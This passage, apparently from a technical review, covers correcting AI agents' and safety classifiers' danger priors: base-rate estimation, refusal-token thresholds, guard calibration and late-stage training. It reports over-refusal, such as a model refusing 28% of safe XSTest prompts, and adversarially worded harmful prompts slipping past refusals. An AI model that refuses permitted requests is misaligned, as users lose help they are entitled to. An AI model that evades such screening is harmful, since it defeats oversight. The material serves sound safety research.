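Saerens and colleagues also give a test for whether the base rate has changed, which compares how well the old and the estimated base rates fit the new cases. The test detected the change in all ten repetitions at every shifted base rate and raised no false alarms at 50%.

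### Inverting the confusion matrix

An older method uses only the classifier's decisions. A confusion matrix records how often the classifier chooses each class for cases that truly belong to each class. Under label shift these proportions stay the same, so

share of each decision in use = confusion matrix × base rates in use

The developer measures the matrix on labelled data, counts the decisions on new data and solves for the base rates. With two classes the solution is

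base rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the share of dangerous cases that the system flags. For the mail agent this gives (9.5% − 5%) / (50% − 5%), or 10%, without any rounds of averaging.

Lipton, Wang and Smola revived the method in 2018. Their version solves directly for the ratio of new to old base rates, then retrains the classifier with each example weighted by the ratio for its class. Unlike EM, it doesn't need the classifier's outputs to be calibrated probabilities.

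However, the formula can give impossible base rates. In an example from Sipka and colleagues, a classifier that is right 80% of the time on each of two classes assigns every case in a small batch to the first, and the formula puts the base rates at 133% and −33%. They propose a version that searches only valid base rates for the ones that best explain the classifier's decisions.

### Re-weighting or retraining

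Sipka and colleagues compared these methods on standard image collections. They trained networks on data with uneven (long-tailed) class frequencies and tested them on data with even ones, or the reverse. Re-weighting means correcting the outputs with the base-rate formula. Retraining means training a new network on the same images, sampled to match the class frequencies in deployment. The table gives accuracy in percent for networks without extra calibration.

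| Images and classes | No correction | Retrained | Re-weighted, true base rates | Re-weighted, EM estimate | Re-weighted, matrix inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, uneven to even | 31.7 | 22.4 | 34.1 | 32.8 | 21.4 |
| Places365, uneven to even | 25.1 | 25.0 | 33.0 | 28.0 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, uneven to even | 34.3 | 30.0 | 37.3 | 34.6 | 19.0 |
| CIFAR-100, even to uneven | 63.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 67.2 | 68.1 |
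| Places365, even to uneven | 58.2 | not tested | 88.1 | 82.6 | 81.2 |

Re-weighting with the true base rates beat retraining in all four comparisons. In three, retraining did worse than no correction, probably because it repeated the same few images of rare classes. The CIFAR-100 comparison that trained on even classes and tested on uneven ones is the closest to putting an agent trained on danger-heavy data into ordinary use. Retraining helped in that case, though less than re-weighting. The evidence is weaker than it appears because Sipka and colleagues retrained only once per setting, while the other figures average five or ten runs.

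Accuracy falls, sometimes sharply, when the base rates have to be estimated. With uneven training data, plain matrix inversion was far less accurate than leaving the classifier unadjusted. Restricting the search to valid base rates recovered most of the lost accuracy, raising it from 17.5% to 27.8% on Places365. EM did slightly better than the restricted method when there were few new images, but Sipka and colleagues advise against estimating base rates when there are extremely few.

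Calibrating the network first had mixed effects. With a method that fits an extra constant for each class, calibration raised the EM result on CIFAR-100 from 67.2% to 69.2% for networks trained on equally frequent classes. On ImageNet, where class frequencies in training were uneven, it lowered the result from 34.6% to 27.3%. Sipka and colleagues suspect that the extra constants fit chance errors in the validation data.

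In a more natural test, a classifier of 10,000 plant species labeled 2,072 new photographs. Calibration followed by EM raised its accuracy from 38.0% to 41.4%.

### The prior a network actually learned

All of these corrections remove the training base rate. When class frequencies are known, the survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) recommends using each class's share of the training data as that rate. But Bhat, More and colleagues (2024), in *Prior2Posterior*, found that a network's effective prior can differ from those shares. They trained a network on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had 200 times as many images as the rarest. The network favoured the common classes even more strongly than their frequencies implied. They attribute such gaps to overfitting and imperfect optimisation.

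Their estimate of the effective prior is the network's average output over its N training images:

effective prior of class y = (1/N) × sum of the network's probabilities for y

They then use this number in place of π_y. On the CIFAR-100 data just described, accuracy was 43.4% without correction, 48.7% after correcting with the training frequencies and 49.6% with the effective prior. Over six versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy was between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points higher with the effective prior than with the training frequencies. In most of these cases, correcting with the training frequencies was enough to get most of the improvement.

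The effective prior matters more when training has several stages. Bhat and colleagues trained some networks further with a loss function that compensates for uneven classes. Correcting these networks with the original class frequencies lowered their accuracy on ImageNet, because the loss function had already removed most of the bias. Correcting with the effective prior raised ImageNet accuracy from 53.8% to 54.7%, and accuracy on the most uneven CIFAR-10 data from 80.8% to 85.8%. An agent also goes through several kinds of training, so the share of danger in any one stage may be a poor guide to the agent's danger prior.

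Sipka and colleagues also found it useful to take the learned prior from the classifier's average output. On Places365, with known base rates, this gave 33.0% accuracy, compared with 28.0% when they took the prior from the class frequencies. On ImageNet the choice made almost no difference.

If half of an agent's training episodes were dangerous but its danger probability averaged 30% across all of them, the correction to a real base rate of 1 in 1,000 per episode would be −6.1 instead of −6.9. This average can mislead if the model has memorised its training cases, as the intensive-care model trained on duplicated patients may have done. It is safer to average over held-out cases with the same share of danger as the training set.

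### When danger is very rare

Image experiments involve classes that are fairly common. Suppose instead that 0.01% of an agent's episodes are dangerous, and that its detector has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. In a million episodes, 100 are dangerous. The detector flags 95 of them, along with about 5,000 safe episodes.

If the developer believes that the false alarm rate is 0.4%, the formula gives

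(0.50945% − 0.4%) / (95% − 0.4%) = 0.116%

The estimate is more than eleven times too high. The developer expected about 4,000 false alarms, so the formula counts the other 1,000 or so flags as real danger, though only 95 are. An error in the false alarm rate shifts the estimate by almost the same amount, and here the error is ten times the quantity being estimated. The hit rate matters much less, since mistaking 95% for 90% would change the estimate by only about 5%.

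A mistake of this size is easy to make. After checking 19,000 safe episodes, a developer would still have a 95% margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 0.01 points, which is still as large as the base rate, would take about 1.9 million episodes. EM has the same problem, because its average output also has to be accurate to within a tiny fraction of a percentage point.

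An estimate of the danger rate that is eleven times too high may still be worth using. An agent that assumes danger in half of all episodes is wrong by 9.2 on the log-odds scale, and using the estimate reduces that error to 2.4. Underestimating the danger rate is more dangerous. If the developer believes the false alarm rate is 0.6%, the formula gives a danger rate of about −0.1%. Rounding that up to zero would make the agent treat danger as impossible, and no evidence could then make it cautious.

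The developer can reduce this error by estimating the base rate with a much stricter threshold than the agent uses for its decisions. Suppose the stricter detector catches 50% of dangerous episodes and flags 0.001% of safe ones. If the developer again underestimates the false alarm rate by a fifth, the estimated base rate will be only 4% too high.

People can also check a sample of the flags. Of 500 flags from the original detector, about nine would be real. Multiplying the total number of flags by that share and dividing by the hit rate gives an estimate of the number of real attacks that doesn't depend on the false alarm rate. With nine real cases, this estimate would be accurate to roughly a factor of two. It still assumes that reviewers can recognise an attack and that the hit rate holds for real attacks. If the detector catches 95% of invented dangers but only 50% of real ones, the estimate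 will be about half the true number.

### Updating the estimate one case at a time

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, replace the repeated averaging of EM with a running count. Their method first counts the predicted classes of the images on which the classifier is most confident. It then takes the remaining images in order of decreasing confidence, corrects each output with the class frequencies counted so far, and adds the most likely class to the count. A last pass corrects every output with the final frequencies and counts again.

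On CIFAR-10, the new method estimated the ratios of new to old base rates with a mean squared error of 0.0021, compared with 0.0032 for EM and 0.0047 for a confusion-matrix method. This test used strongly shifted class frequencies, 2,500 validation images and calibration that included a constant for each class. Without calibration, the confusion-matrix method was clearly better than both of the others. The new method is therefore an improvement mainly for developers who can calibrate well.

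It also looks unsuitable for rare danger. If no case in the confident starting group has the label "danger", the estimated base rate of danger is zero, and multiplying by zero keeps it there. Starting with too many dangerous labels can fail as well. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the mail agent sees its sign in 5,045 of 100,000 episodes, and the method begins by counting all of these as dangerous. The running estimate ends at about 5%. In the last pass, an episode with the sign has only a 35% chance of danger at that base rate, so the method labels every episode safe and returns zero. (The method assumes a fairly accurate classifier, which an agent with a single weak sign is not.)

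Zhang and colleagues also report that when class frequencies shifted strongly, every correction method they tested raised the classifier's overall accuracy but significantly lowered its average hit rate per class. They conclude that current ways of adapting classifiers are not consistently effective. But part of the drop in hit rate comes from always choosing the most likely class, which is seldom a very rare one. A decision threshold based on how serious each kind of error is avoids this problem.

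Despite its name, the incremental method works on one complete batch, and Zhang and colleagues leave continuous streams of data to future work.

### Testing a proposed correction as outcomes arrive

Sometimes a developer already has a plausible base rate, perhaps from incident reports, and wants to know whether observed outcomes support it. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) provides a test. The developer fixes the correction in advance. Each time the true outcome of a case becomes known, the developer divides the probability the corrected model gave that outcome by the probability the original model gave it, then multiplies the result into a running product.

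If the original model's probabilities are right, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20. The developer can therefore check the product after every case and stop as soon as it passes 20. Stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary significance test.

For the mail agent, the original model gives a 66% chance of safety when there is no sign, and the model corrected to 1 in 1,000 gives 99.95%. Each safe episode without the sign multiplies the product by 1.53, so eight in a row bring it above 20. A dangerous episode with the sign would divide it by about 92.

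Eight safe episodes show only that the proposed correction predicts better than a model that expects danger half the time. They can't establish a base rate of 1 in 1,000, because a correction to 1 in 100 would have passed just as quickly. Choi states that the test supports a correction without measuring the size of the shift. The mail agent would need about 3,300 episodes, all safe, to support 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 1,000.

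Choi tried the method only in simulations of regression, where the outcome is a number instead of a class. When the original model was well calibrated, the test wrongly supported a correction within 200 observations in 3.25% of 2,000 trials. When the model underestimated the variance of the outcomes by a factor of two, the rate rose to 36.45%. For an agent, the test could similarly support a change of base rate that only compensates for some other error in its probabilities.

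Outcomes are also harder to obtain for agents than in a simulation. If nobody notices a successful attack, the developer will record the episode as safe, and the product will grow in favour of a base rate that is too low. The developer should also use one score per episode rather than one per action. Ten actions in one hijacked session share a single outcome, so counting them separately would give that session ten times its proper weight, both in Choi's test and in the estimates from unlabelled data. A less cautious agent also encounters different situations, so the developer has to measure the detector's hit rate and false alarm rate again after the correction.

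## Moving a language model's refusal threshold with refusal tokens

Fraud models and image classifiers output scores that a developer can adjust, but a chat model outputs text, so its decision to refuse is expressed in the wording of its reply.

In December 2024, Jain and colleagues proposed training the model to begin each response with a token that indicates whether it is refusing. A token is a word or a piece of a word. A language model writes one token at a time, and each time it first assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The developer can therefore compare the probability of the refusal token with a threshold before the model writes anything else.

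### Putting the decision in one token

Jain and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B, a small open model, on answers that each begin with one of two new tokens, "refuse" or "respond". The training data included about 10,000 requests that the model should refuse and about 1,000 harmless requests that resemble them. *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* (Alagharu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each: a request for a guide to manipulating people for personal gain, and a question about how to manipulate the Sorting Hat from the Harry Potter books.

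For each request, the model gives the refuse token a probability p. The developer chooses a threshold T, and the system starts the reply with the refuse token only if p is above T. The rest of the reply matches its first token, because every refusal in training came after the refuse token and every answer came after the other token. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) points out that the model can compute p in a single pass, without writing the reply. A developer can therefore record p once for each request and test any number of thresholds on the recorded values.

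Raising T reduces false refusals but also lets through more requests the model should refuse. Jain and colleagues measured this trade-off on 1,000 requests the model should refuse and 379 it should answer. A developer can choose a T that gives a tolerable rate of false refusals, or the T with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of refusals that are correct with the share of bad requests refused.

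F1 is a poor guide to choosing a threshold when bad requests make up a far larger share of the test set than of real use. Alagharu and colleagues found that the model refused 94.0% of the requests it should refuse and 11.9% of the near-misses, which it should answer. That is about 940 correct refusals and 45 false ones on the test set, for an F1 of 0.95. If only 1 in 1,000 requests were bad and the error rates stayed the same, a million requests would produce 940 correct refusals and about 118,600 false ones, and F1 would fall to 0.016. Ordinary requests are easier than near-misses, so the real F1 would be higher. Still, the threshold with the best F1 on the test set is unlikely to be the best one in use.

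Jain and colleagues obtained a better trade-off when the training data included the near-misses. Training on near-misses improves the trade-off curve because the model learns to tell similar requests apart, whereas changing the threshold only selects a point on the curve. This agrees with earlier evidence from *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*.

The group also trained a version with a separate token for each of five kinds of refusal. These cover requests that lack necessary details, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities, treat the model as a person or raise safety concerns. Each token can have its own threshold, which helps correct a danger prior because only the last kind concerns danger. A model with a single refuse token learns how often to refuse for any reason, and people leave out a detail far more often than they ask for something dangerous.

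### What the threshold does to the odds

A language model turns the logits of its tokens into probabilities in the same way as an image classifier does for its classes. Adding a number b to the refuse token's logit therefore gives

new odds of refusal = old odds of refusal × e^b

This has the same form as the base-rate correction for fraud models. If the system refuses whenever the refuse token has a probability above 50%, adding b has the same effect as moving that threshold to T, where b = −log(T/(1 − T)). The mail agent's correction of −6.9 is equivalent to raising the threshold from 50% to 99.9%. The two methods differ if the system samples the first token. It then refuses a request with an adjusted refusal probability of 10% on one attempt in ten, while a threshold gives the same decision every time.

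The best value of T depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose p is a calibrated probability of danger for training data in which half the episodes were dangerous, but only 1 in 1,000 real episodes is dangerous. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the agent should stop at a real probability of about 2%, which corresponds to T = 95%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, T should stay at 50%, because the training data already inflates the odds of danger by about 1,000 times.

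These calculations require p to be a calibrated probability of danger, which is doubtful. The refuse token's probability reflects how often the training answers were refusals, whatever the reason. Language models also tend to be overconfident. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) asked six open models whether to flag about 1,400 pieces of content, half of them harmful, and read the probabilities of the two answers. All six models were overconfident. Dividing each model's log-odds by a fitted constant, called a temperature, reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0.

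If a refuse token were as overconfident as these models, a threshold of 95% would be much too low. The threshold should be 99.97% at a temperature of 2.7, and only about two parts in a trillion below 100% at 9.0. (Setting such a threshold on the log-odds is better, because ordinary computer arithmetic may round the probability to 1.) Jain and colleagues avoided the problem by sweeping T instead of calculating it. A sweep works on uncalibrated scores as long as requests to refuse tend to score higher than requests to answer.

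Temperature scaling doesn't correct the base rate. It leaves a probability of 50% unchanged, so decisions made at a 50% threshold stay the same. Hu also fitted the temperatures to balanced data, so the rescaled probabilities are still calibrated for a setting where half of all content is harmful. As with image classifiers, the developer has to divide the log-odds by the temperature before adding the base-rate constant.

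Dedicated guard models, which classify requests or replies for another model, are usually better calibrated. On benchmarks with no known overlap with the guards' training data, Hu found that four guards had an average calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. But *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers it tested but had less reliable confidence estimates. It also counted wrong predictions made with more than 90% confidence. These errors are especially harmful when danger is rare, because the right threshold is then often near the top of the scale and may still not exclude them.

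Before using a guard's probability, a developer should also check which event it refers to. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to predict whether a reply in progress would end up unsafe. They stopped replies after a few tokens, generated 16 continuations of each and used the share judged unsafe as the training target. For Qwen3-8B on one of three datasets, the guard's calibration error was 0.025, against 0.098 for the strongest competing method. But a dangerous request gets a low score if the model is about to refuse it, so the score isn't the probability that the request is dangerous. The training prompts were also all harmful, so the guard's calibration on ordinary requests is uncertain.

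### Refusal scores for models without the token

Most models have no refuse token, but their refusals often begin in similar ways. A developer can add up the probabilities of typical first tokens, such as "Sorry", to get a total P_R. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering to Say No*, turn this total into log-odds:

refusal score = log(P_R / (1 − P_R))

They use the score to measure the effect of another method, but a developer could also compare it with a threshold. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) instead compares typical openings of refusals with typical openings of helpful answers, such as "Sure" and "Here". All 300 refusals it collected from Qwen2.5-Omni began with "I'm", and none of the 180 helpful answers began with "I". This list of openings suits that model, but it would fail for a model that starts helpful answers with "I'll".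 *Do Stop Me Now* describes having to write such a list by hand as a drawback of the method.

A score based on a single phrase can miss a lot. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would begin its response with "I can't". That phrase covered about 88% of the model's refusals, and the score had an AUC of only 0.764 on a balanced sample. The model also answered 37.3% of the harmful prompts, so even a perfect predictor of its refusals would have failed to flag those prompts as dangerous.

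The scores a model gives to possible first tokens can still indicate that a prompt is dangerous, even when the model goes on to answer it. Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) found in *Toxicity Detection for Free* that Llama 2 gave refusal tokens higher scores on toxic prompts than on benign ones, even when a refusal remained unlikely. Using only the logit of "Cannot", they correctly classified 94.6% of the prompts in the ToxicChat test set. A detector that never flagged anything would have classified 92.9% correctly, because that share of the prompts was benign. When the threshold allowed false alarms on only 0.1% of benign prompts, the "Cannot" logit caught 8.3% of toxic ones.

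The same group did much better by fitting a logistic regression to the logits of all possible first tokens, which caught 42.5% of toxic prompts at the same false alarm rate. The base-rate formula suits this regression well because it is trained on toxicity labels instead of imitating refusals. Toxic prompts made up 384 of its 5,082 training examples, so correcting it to a base rate of 1 toxic prompt in 1,000 means subtracting 4.4 from its log-odds.

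All of these scores require access to token probabilities, which some companies withhold. Hu could not read them for GPT-5.4-mini and instead used the confidence the model stated on a scale from 1 to 10. For all six open models, this stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probabilities, but a ten-step scale is too coarse for a threshold of 0.1%.

The wording of the prompt can also change the score. In Hu's experiments, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed the direction of the errors in four of twelve combinations of model and benchmark. A developer who changes the instructions therefore has to recheck the threshold.

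### Choosing the threshold from real traffic

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and screens them with the logistic regression from *Toxicity Detection for Free*. The table below applies the regression's ToxicChat results at three thresholds to these requests. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of dangerous requests caught and the share of safe requests let through.

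| Safe requests flagged | Dangerous requests caught | Balanced accuracy | False alarms per day | Dangers caught per day | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.3% | 94.2% | 9,990 | 98 | 1% |
| 1% | 81.2% | 90.1% | 999 | 81 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 42.5% | 71.2% | 100 | 43 | 30% |

A developer who chose among these thresholds on a balanced test set would pick the first. With that threshold, the developer would see about ten correct alarms for each false one on the test set, but about 100 false alarms for each correct one in use.

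The first threshold may still be the right choice. It does the least total harm of the three if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, but the second is best if a miss is 50 times as bad. A developer who relies on the balanced test set will misjudge the number of alarms and also make an unstated assumption about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

That assumption is easy to work out. Maximising balanced accuracy is the same as maximising the Youden index, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. If π is the base rate of danger per request, the average cost is

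(1 − π) × false alarm rate × C_false alarm + π × miss rate × C_miss

The Youden index gives the two error rates equal weight, which is right only if C_miss / C_false alarm = (1 − π)/π, where π is the base rate. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a miss would have to be 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Alagharu and colleagues used the index to set a threshold for detecting harmful prompts, and so did *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), which trained classifiers to screen text.

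*Beyond Red-Teaming* evaluated its classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, which is too few to estimate daily false alarms. Even if a classifier flagged none of the harmless examples, its false alarm rate could be as high as 3%, or about 3,000 false alarms a day for this service. The ToxicChat test set is larger, but the last row of the table still depends on only four or five of its 4,721 benign prompts, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 220 false alarms a day.

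With real traffic, the developer can choose the threshold more directly:

1. Record the score for a large random sample of real requests. The model doesn't need to write the replies.
2. Decide how many alarms a day are acceptable, and set T so that this share of the sample is above it. With 100,000 requests and a limit of 0.1%, about 100 are above T, which fixes the alarm rate to within about 20%.
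3. Have people check a sample of the alarms. Some will be real dangers, so the alarm rate is not the same as the false alarm rate.
4. Measure the hit rate on a separate set of dangerous requests, and use the cost formula to check whether the limit in step 2 was sensible.

The second step needs no labels, so it is practical when danger is rare. It also works with an uncalibrated score. The fourth step is harder because invented dangerous requests may be easier to detect than real ones.

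Anthropic sets thresholds in a similar way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For several versions, the researchers set the threshold to refuse or flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. When they ran their final system on production traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05%, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for an earlier system.

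One version used two classifiers. The first needed less computation, and its threshold was low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. It passed about 10% of traffic to the second. Its threshold could be low because a false alarm at this stage wastes some computation but doesn't interrupt the user. Only the second classifier could cause a refusal, so its threshold had to be much stricter.

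Choosing a different model is a poor substitute for moving the threshold. Hu compares models using the same formula for weighing the two errors and finds that OLMo-2-7B does best when at most 5% of content is harmful and both errors are equally bad. OLMo-2-7B flags 9.8% of harmless content and misses 54.1% of harmful content, so when 5% of content is harmful, it is wrong on 12% of items. Flagging nothing would be wrong on only 5%. Adding a constant to any model's log-odds would change the balance between the two errors, so Hu's conclusion that the choice of model determines this balance holds only if every model keeps its default threshold.

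### Where one threshold is not enough

The error rates at a given threshold depend heavily on the kind of request. Alagharu and colleagues tested Jain's model on several sets of prompts. Among harmless prompts, it refused 4.8% of those written to resemble attacks and 28.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution. Among harmful prompts, it refused 94.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest but only 20.5% of those that used adversarial wording. Raising T would reduce the false refusals in XSTest but let even more of the adversarial prompts through.

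A system needs better evidence of whether a prompt is harmful to reduce both errors. Alagharu and colleagues trained a small classifier to judge this from the model's internal activations. They then adjusted the activations towards or away from refusal, using the category tokens to choose the type of refusal. False refusals on XSTest fell from 28.0% to 3.6%, while refusals of the adversarial harmful prompts rose from 20.5% to 44.6%.

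*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) presents a method for reducing over-refusal in existing models without adding a refusal token. The method runs the model with and without a system prompt that strongly encourages refusal, then compares the next-token probabilities to find which tokens belong to a refusal. This comparison changes with each request and each position in the reply, so an adjustment based on it is not a base-rate correction, which adds the same constant every time.

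None of these studies tested an agent that acts over many steps. Jain and colleagues measured single replies, where the model decides once whether to refuse. An agent's output may begin with a tool call, so a list of typical refusal openings would be of little use. A developer could train the agent to produce a refuse token before every action, but a threshold that rarely causes a false alarm on one action may often cause at least one false alarm over a whole episode of many actions.

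The classifiers Cunningham and colleagues describe come somewhat closer to this situation, because they can check a reply repeatedly while the model is writing it. The 0.1% limit applies to the share of traffic refused or flagged, regardless of the number of checks. For an agent, the equivalent would be to replay recorded episodes and choose the threshold at which an acceptable share of them contains at least one alarm.

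## Adding a last training stage on ordinary tasks

Many agents output only their next action, so a developer has no danger score to adjust. The developer can instead train the agent a little longer on tasks where danger is as rare as it is in actual use. This builds the correction into the agent's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. However, the agent may forget how to recognise danger, because these tasks contain so little of it.

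### How training finds the base rate

Consider a model that computes its log-odds of danger by adding up a weight for each sign it detects and a constant b, the bias. Training reduces the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If p is the predicted probability of danger, and y is 1 for a dangerous episode and 0 for a safe one, the derivative of the loss with respect to the bias is

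dL/db = p − y

Averaged over many episodes, this is the mean prediction minus the share of dangerous episodes. Training therefore lowers the bias while the mean prediction is higher than that share, and stops changing it once the two are equal.

The mail agent predicts a 91% chance of danger with the warning sign and 34% without it. If 1 in 1,000 episodes is dangerous, its mean prediction starts at 37%, so training lowers the bias quickly at first, then more slowly as the predictions fall. If training adjusts only the bias, with a step size of 0.1, the danger prior reaches 1 in 10 after about 140 steps, 1 in 100 after about 1,200 and 1 in 500 after about 7,200. These figures are for plain gradient descent, whereas the optimisers that developers use for language models rescale their steps. A short stage can remove most of a large error in the prior and still leave it well above the real base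 rate.

Training normally adjusts both the bias and the weight on the warning sign. The agent at first overestimates danger in episodes with the sign, so training lowers both. At the start, the mail agent's estimated odds of danger are 19 times as high with the sign as without it. When training adjusts both numbers, this ratio falls to about 6 within 2,500 steps. It would take tens of thousands more steps to return to 19, because only dangerous episodes can raise the weight and they are rare.

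If 1 in 1,000 episodes is dangerous, a set of 10,000 contains about 10 dangerous ones, and 77% of batches of 256 contain none. The average loss on this data would also barely rise if the agent lost the skill. If the mail agent ignored the sign and always predicted the base rate, its average loss would rise by 0.14 on half-and-half data but by only 0.0008 on natural-frequency data.

### Two-stage training in image recognition

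*Brain Tumor Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2015) describes a close precedent. Its network labels each point of a brain scan as healthy or as one of four kinds of tumour tissue, and 98% of the points are healthy. The researchers first trained the network on data in which all five labels were equally common. They then retrained only the output layer, using data with label frequencies closer to the natural ones. The table gives the results for whole tumours.

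| Training | Tumour points found | Flagged points that are tumour | Overlap with the true tumour (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 96% | 67% | 0.78 |
| Both stages | 80% | 93% | 0.85 |

(The paper labels the third column "specificity", but the figures fit its overlap scores only if they are the share of flagged points that are tumour.)

The second stage cut false alarms to about an eighth of their previous level and made misses five times as common. This is an improvement if both errors are equally bad, but if missing a tumour point were more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, the network would have done better without the second stage. The network always picks the most likely label, so if misses are worse than false alarms, a developer whose last stage succeeds has to lower the threshold for flagging danger afterwards, just as after correcting the log-odds.

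Other groups adopted the scheme. *Segmentation of Glioma Tumors in Brain Using Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2017) weighted the second stage so that a healthy patch counted eight times as much as a patch of most tumour types. *Exploiting bilateral symmetry in brain lesion segmentation* (2019) again retrained only the final layer on more realistic data.

The best-known work on two-stage training uses the opposite order, because it aims to recognise rare and common classes equally well. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, trained on natural frequencies first and gave rare classes more weight only in a final stage with smaller updates. On 437,513 photographs of 8,142 species, this schedule alone cut the error rate from 42.9% to 36.3%. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for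 Long-Tailed Recognition*, trained a whole network for 90 passes through the data, then froze it and trained a new last layer for 10 passes with every class equally common.

Both groups found that networks learn better internal features from natural frequencies than from rebalanced data. This may not rule out enriching an agent's training, because they rebalanced by repeating or re-weighting the same few images of each rare class, whereas enrichment can add new dangerous cases. *Feature Generation for Long-tail Classification* (2021) mentions another drawback of the two-stage method, which is that the retrained last layer may no longer suit the features beneath it.

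Kang and colleagues also found that, after training on uneven data, a network's weights were larger for common classes than for rare ones, and its biases had a negligible effect. So a network doesn't necessarily store the base rate in its bias. When it doesn't, adjusting the bias alone may not be enough, because larger weights stretch a class's scores as well as shifting them.

Retraining every weight can lower accuracy on rare classes. In *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, the researchers retrained all of CLIP, a model that had learned from images paired with text, on data with uneven class frequencies. This raised accuracy on common classes and lowered it on rare ones, even though the loss function already compensated for the frequencies. On the scene collection Places-LT, overall accuracy was 46.4%, against 48.5% when they trained only a classifier on top of the frozen model.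 Full retraining had distorted how the model represented the training images of rare classes, so they no longer matched its representations of new images from those classes. When that happens, the label shift assumption no longer holds and a base-rate correction can't repair the errors. The researchers got better results by updating between 0.1% and 2% of the weights, even when they chose those weights arbitrarily.

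### Changing the prior without losing the skill

Training only the bias is the safest option. It amounts to fitting the single constant described for fraud models, so it can't change how the model ranks cases by danger. But a language model that outputs actions rarely has a single number for danger. Its last layer scores every token in the vocabulary, so retraining the whole layer could change far more than the model's caution. If the model has a refusal token, the developer could retrain only the weights for that token.

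Small updates are easier to apply to any model. The developer can lower the step size, stop early or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. All three limit forgetting, but they also limit the change the developer wants.

A penalty for departing from the earlier model has the same weakness. Suppose the mail agent's training minimises the log loss plus an equally weighted penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of its new predictions from its old ones. Fully correcting the base rate would reduce the loss by as much as it increased the penalty, so training would settle between the old and corrected estimates. The developer could avoid this by subtracting 6.9 from the old log-odds before measuring the divergence, but a developer who can make that correction doesn't need further training.

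Replay means mixing dangerous episodes from the earlier training into the last stage. If 1,000 of them were added to 9,990 ordinary safe episodes without reweighting, the agent would learn a base rate of 9% per episode. If each dangerous episode counts for a hundredth of a safe one, the weighted base rate is 1 in 1,000, though a batch of 256 episodes still contains 23 dangerous ones on average. The replayed episodes then have the same total weight as ten natural ones, but the agent practises on 1,000 different dangers instead of ten.

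To set these weights, the developer has to know the real base rate, which ordinary data would otherwise have supplied. The weights' effect may also fade as training continues, which is another reason to keep the stage short. Cao and colleagues cite a study by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting examples had little effect on networks trained without regularisation, the usual restraints against overfitting. Replay also can't make up for invented dangers that differ from real ones.

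### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

The closest evidence on agents comes from *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026). It used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 multi-step tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate but carry a risk. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of diabetes medicine but doesn't specify the new amount. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, guessed a dose and entered it, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, the same model asked for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

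The experiment had four steps:

1. Plaut ran 27 models on all 144 tasks, and two evaluator models scored each of the 3,888 records.
2. Two records of the same task formed a training pair if their scores differed by at least two points. There were between 10,151 and 13,380 pairs per evaluator for safety alone or helpfulness alone.
3. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters trained on pairs from 72 of the tasks. The training method was direct preference optimisation, which makes the better record more probable relative to the worse one and limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Some models trained on safety, some on helpfulness, and some on one after the other.
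4. Each trained model then attempted the other 72 tasks, and the evaluator that had not scored its training data scored the results.

Plaut repeated this with three random divisions of the tasks and two strengths of the limit on movement. To measure how much safety survived, Plaut compared three versions of each model:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

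A value of 100% means that the helpfulness stage removed none of the safety gain, and 0% means that it removed all of it.

| Model | Safety persistence, weaker limit | Safety persistence, stronger limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 89% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 79% | 64% |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% | 105% |
| Average | 84% | 84% |

The value above 100% may be noise. When the order was reversed and safety training came second, only 11% of the helpfulness gain remained on average with the weaker limit and 4% with the stronger one.

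The limit on how far training could move the models doesn't explain the result, because it applied equally to the safety stage, which changed the models much more. But an ineffective helpfulness stage would also produce a high persistence figure. Plaut doubts this explanation but has not ruled it out.

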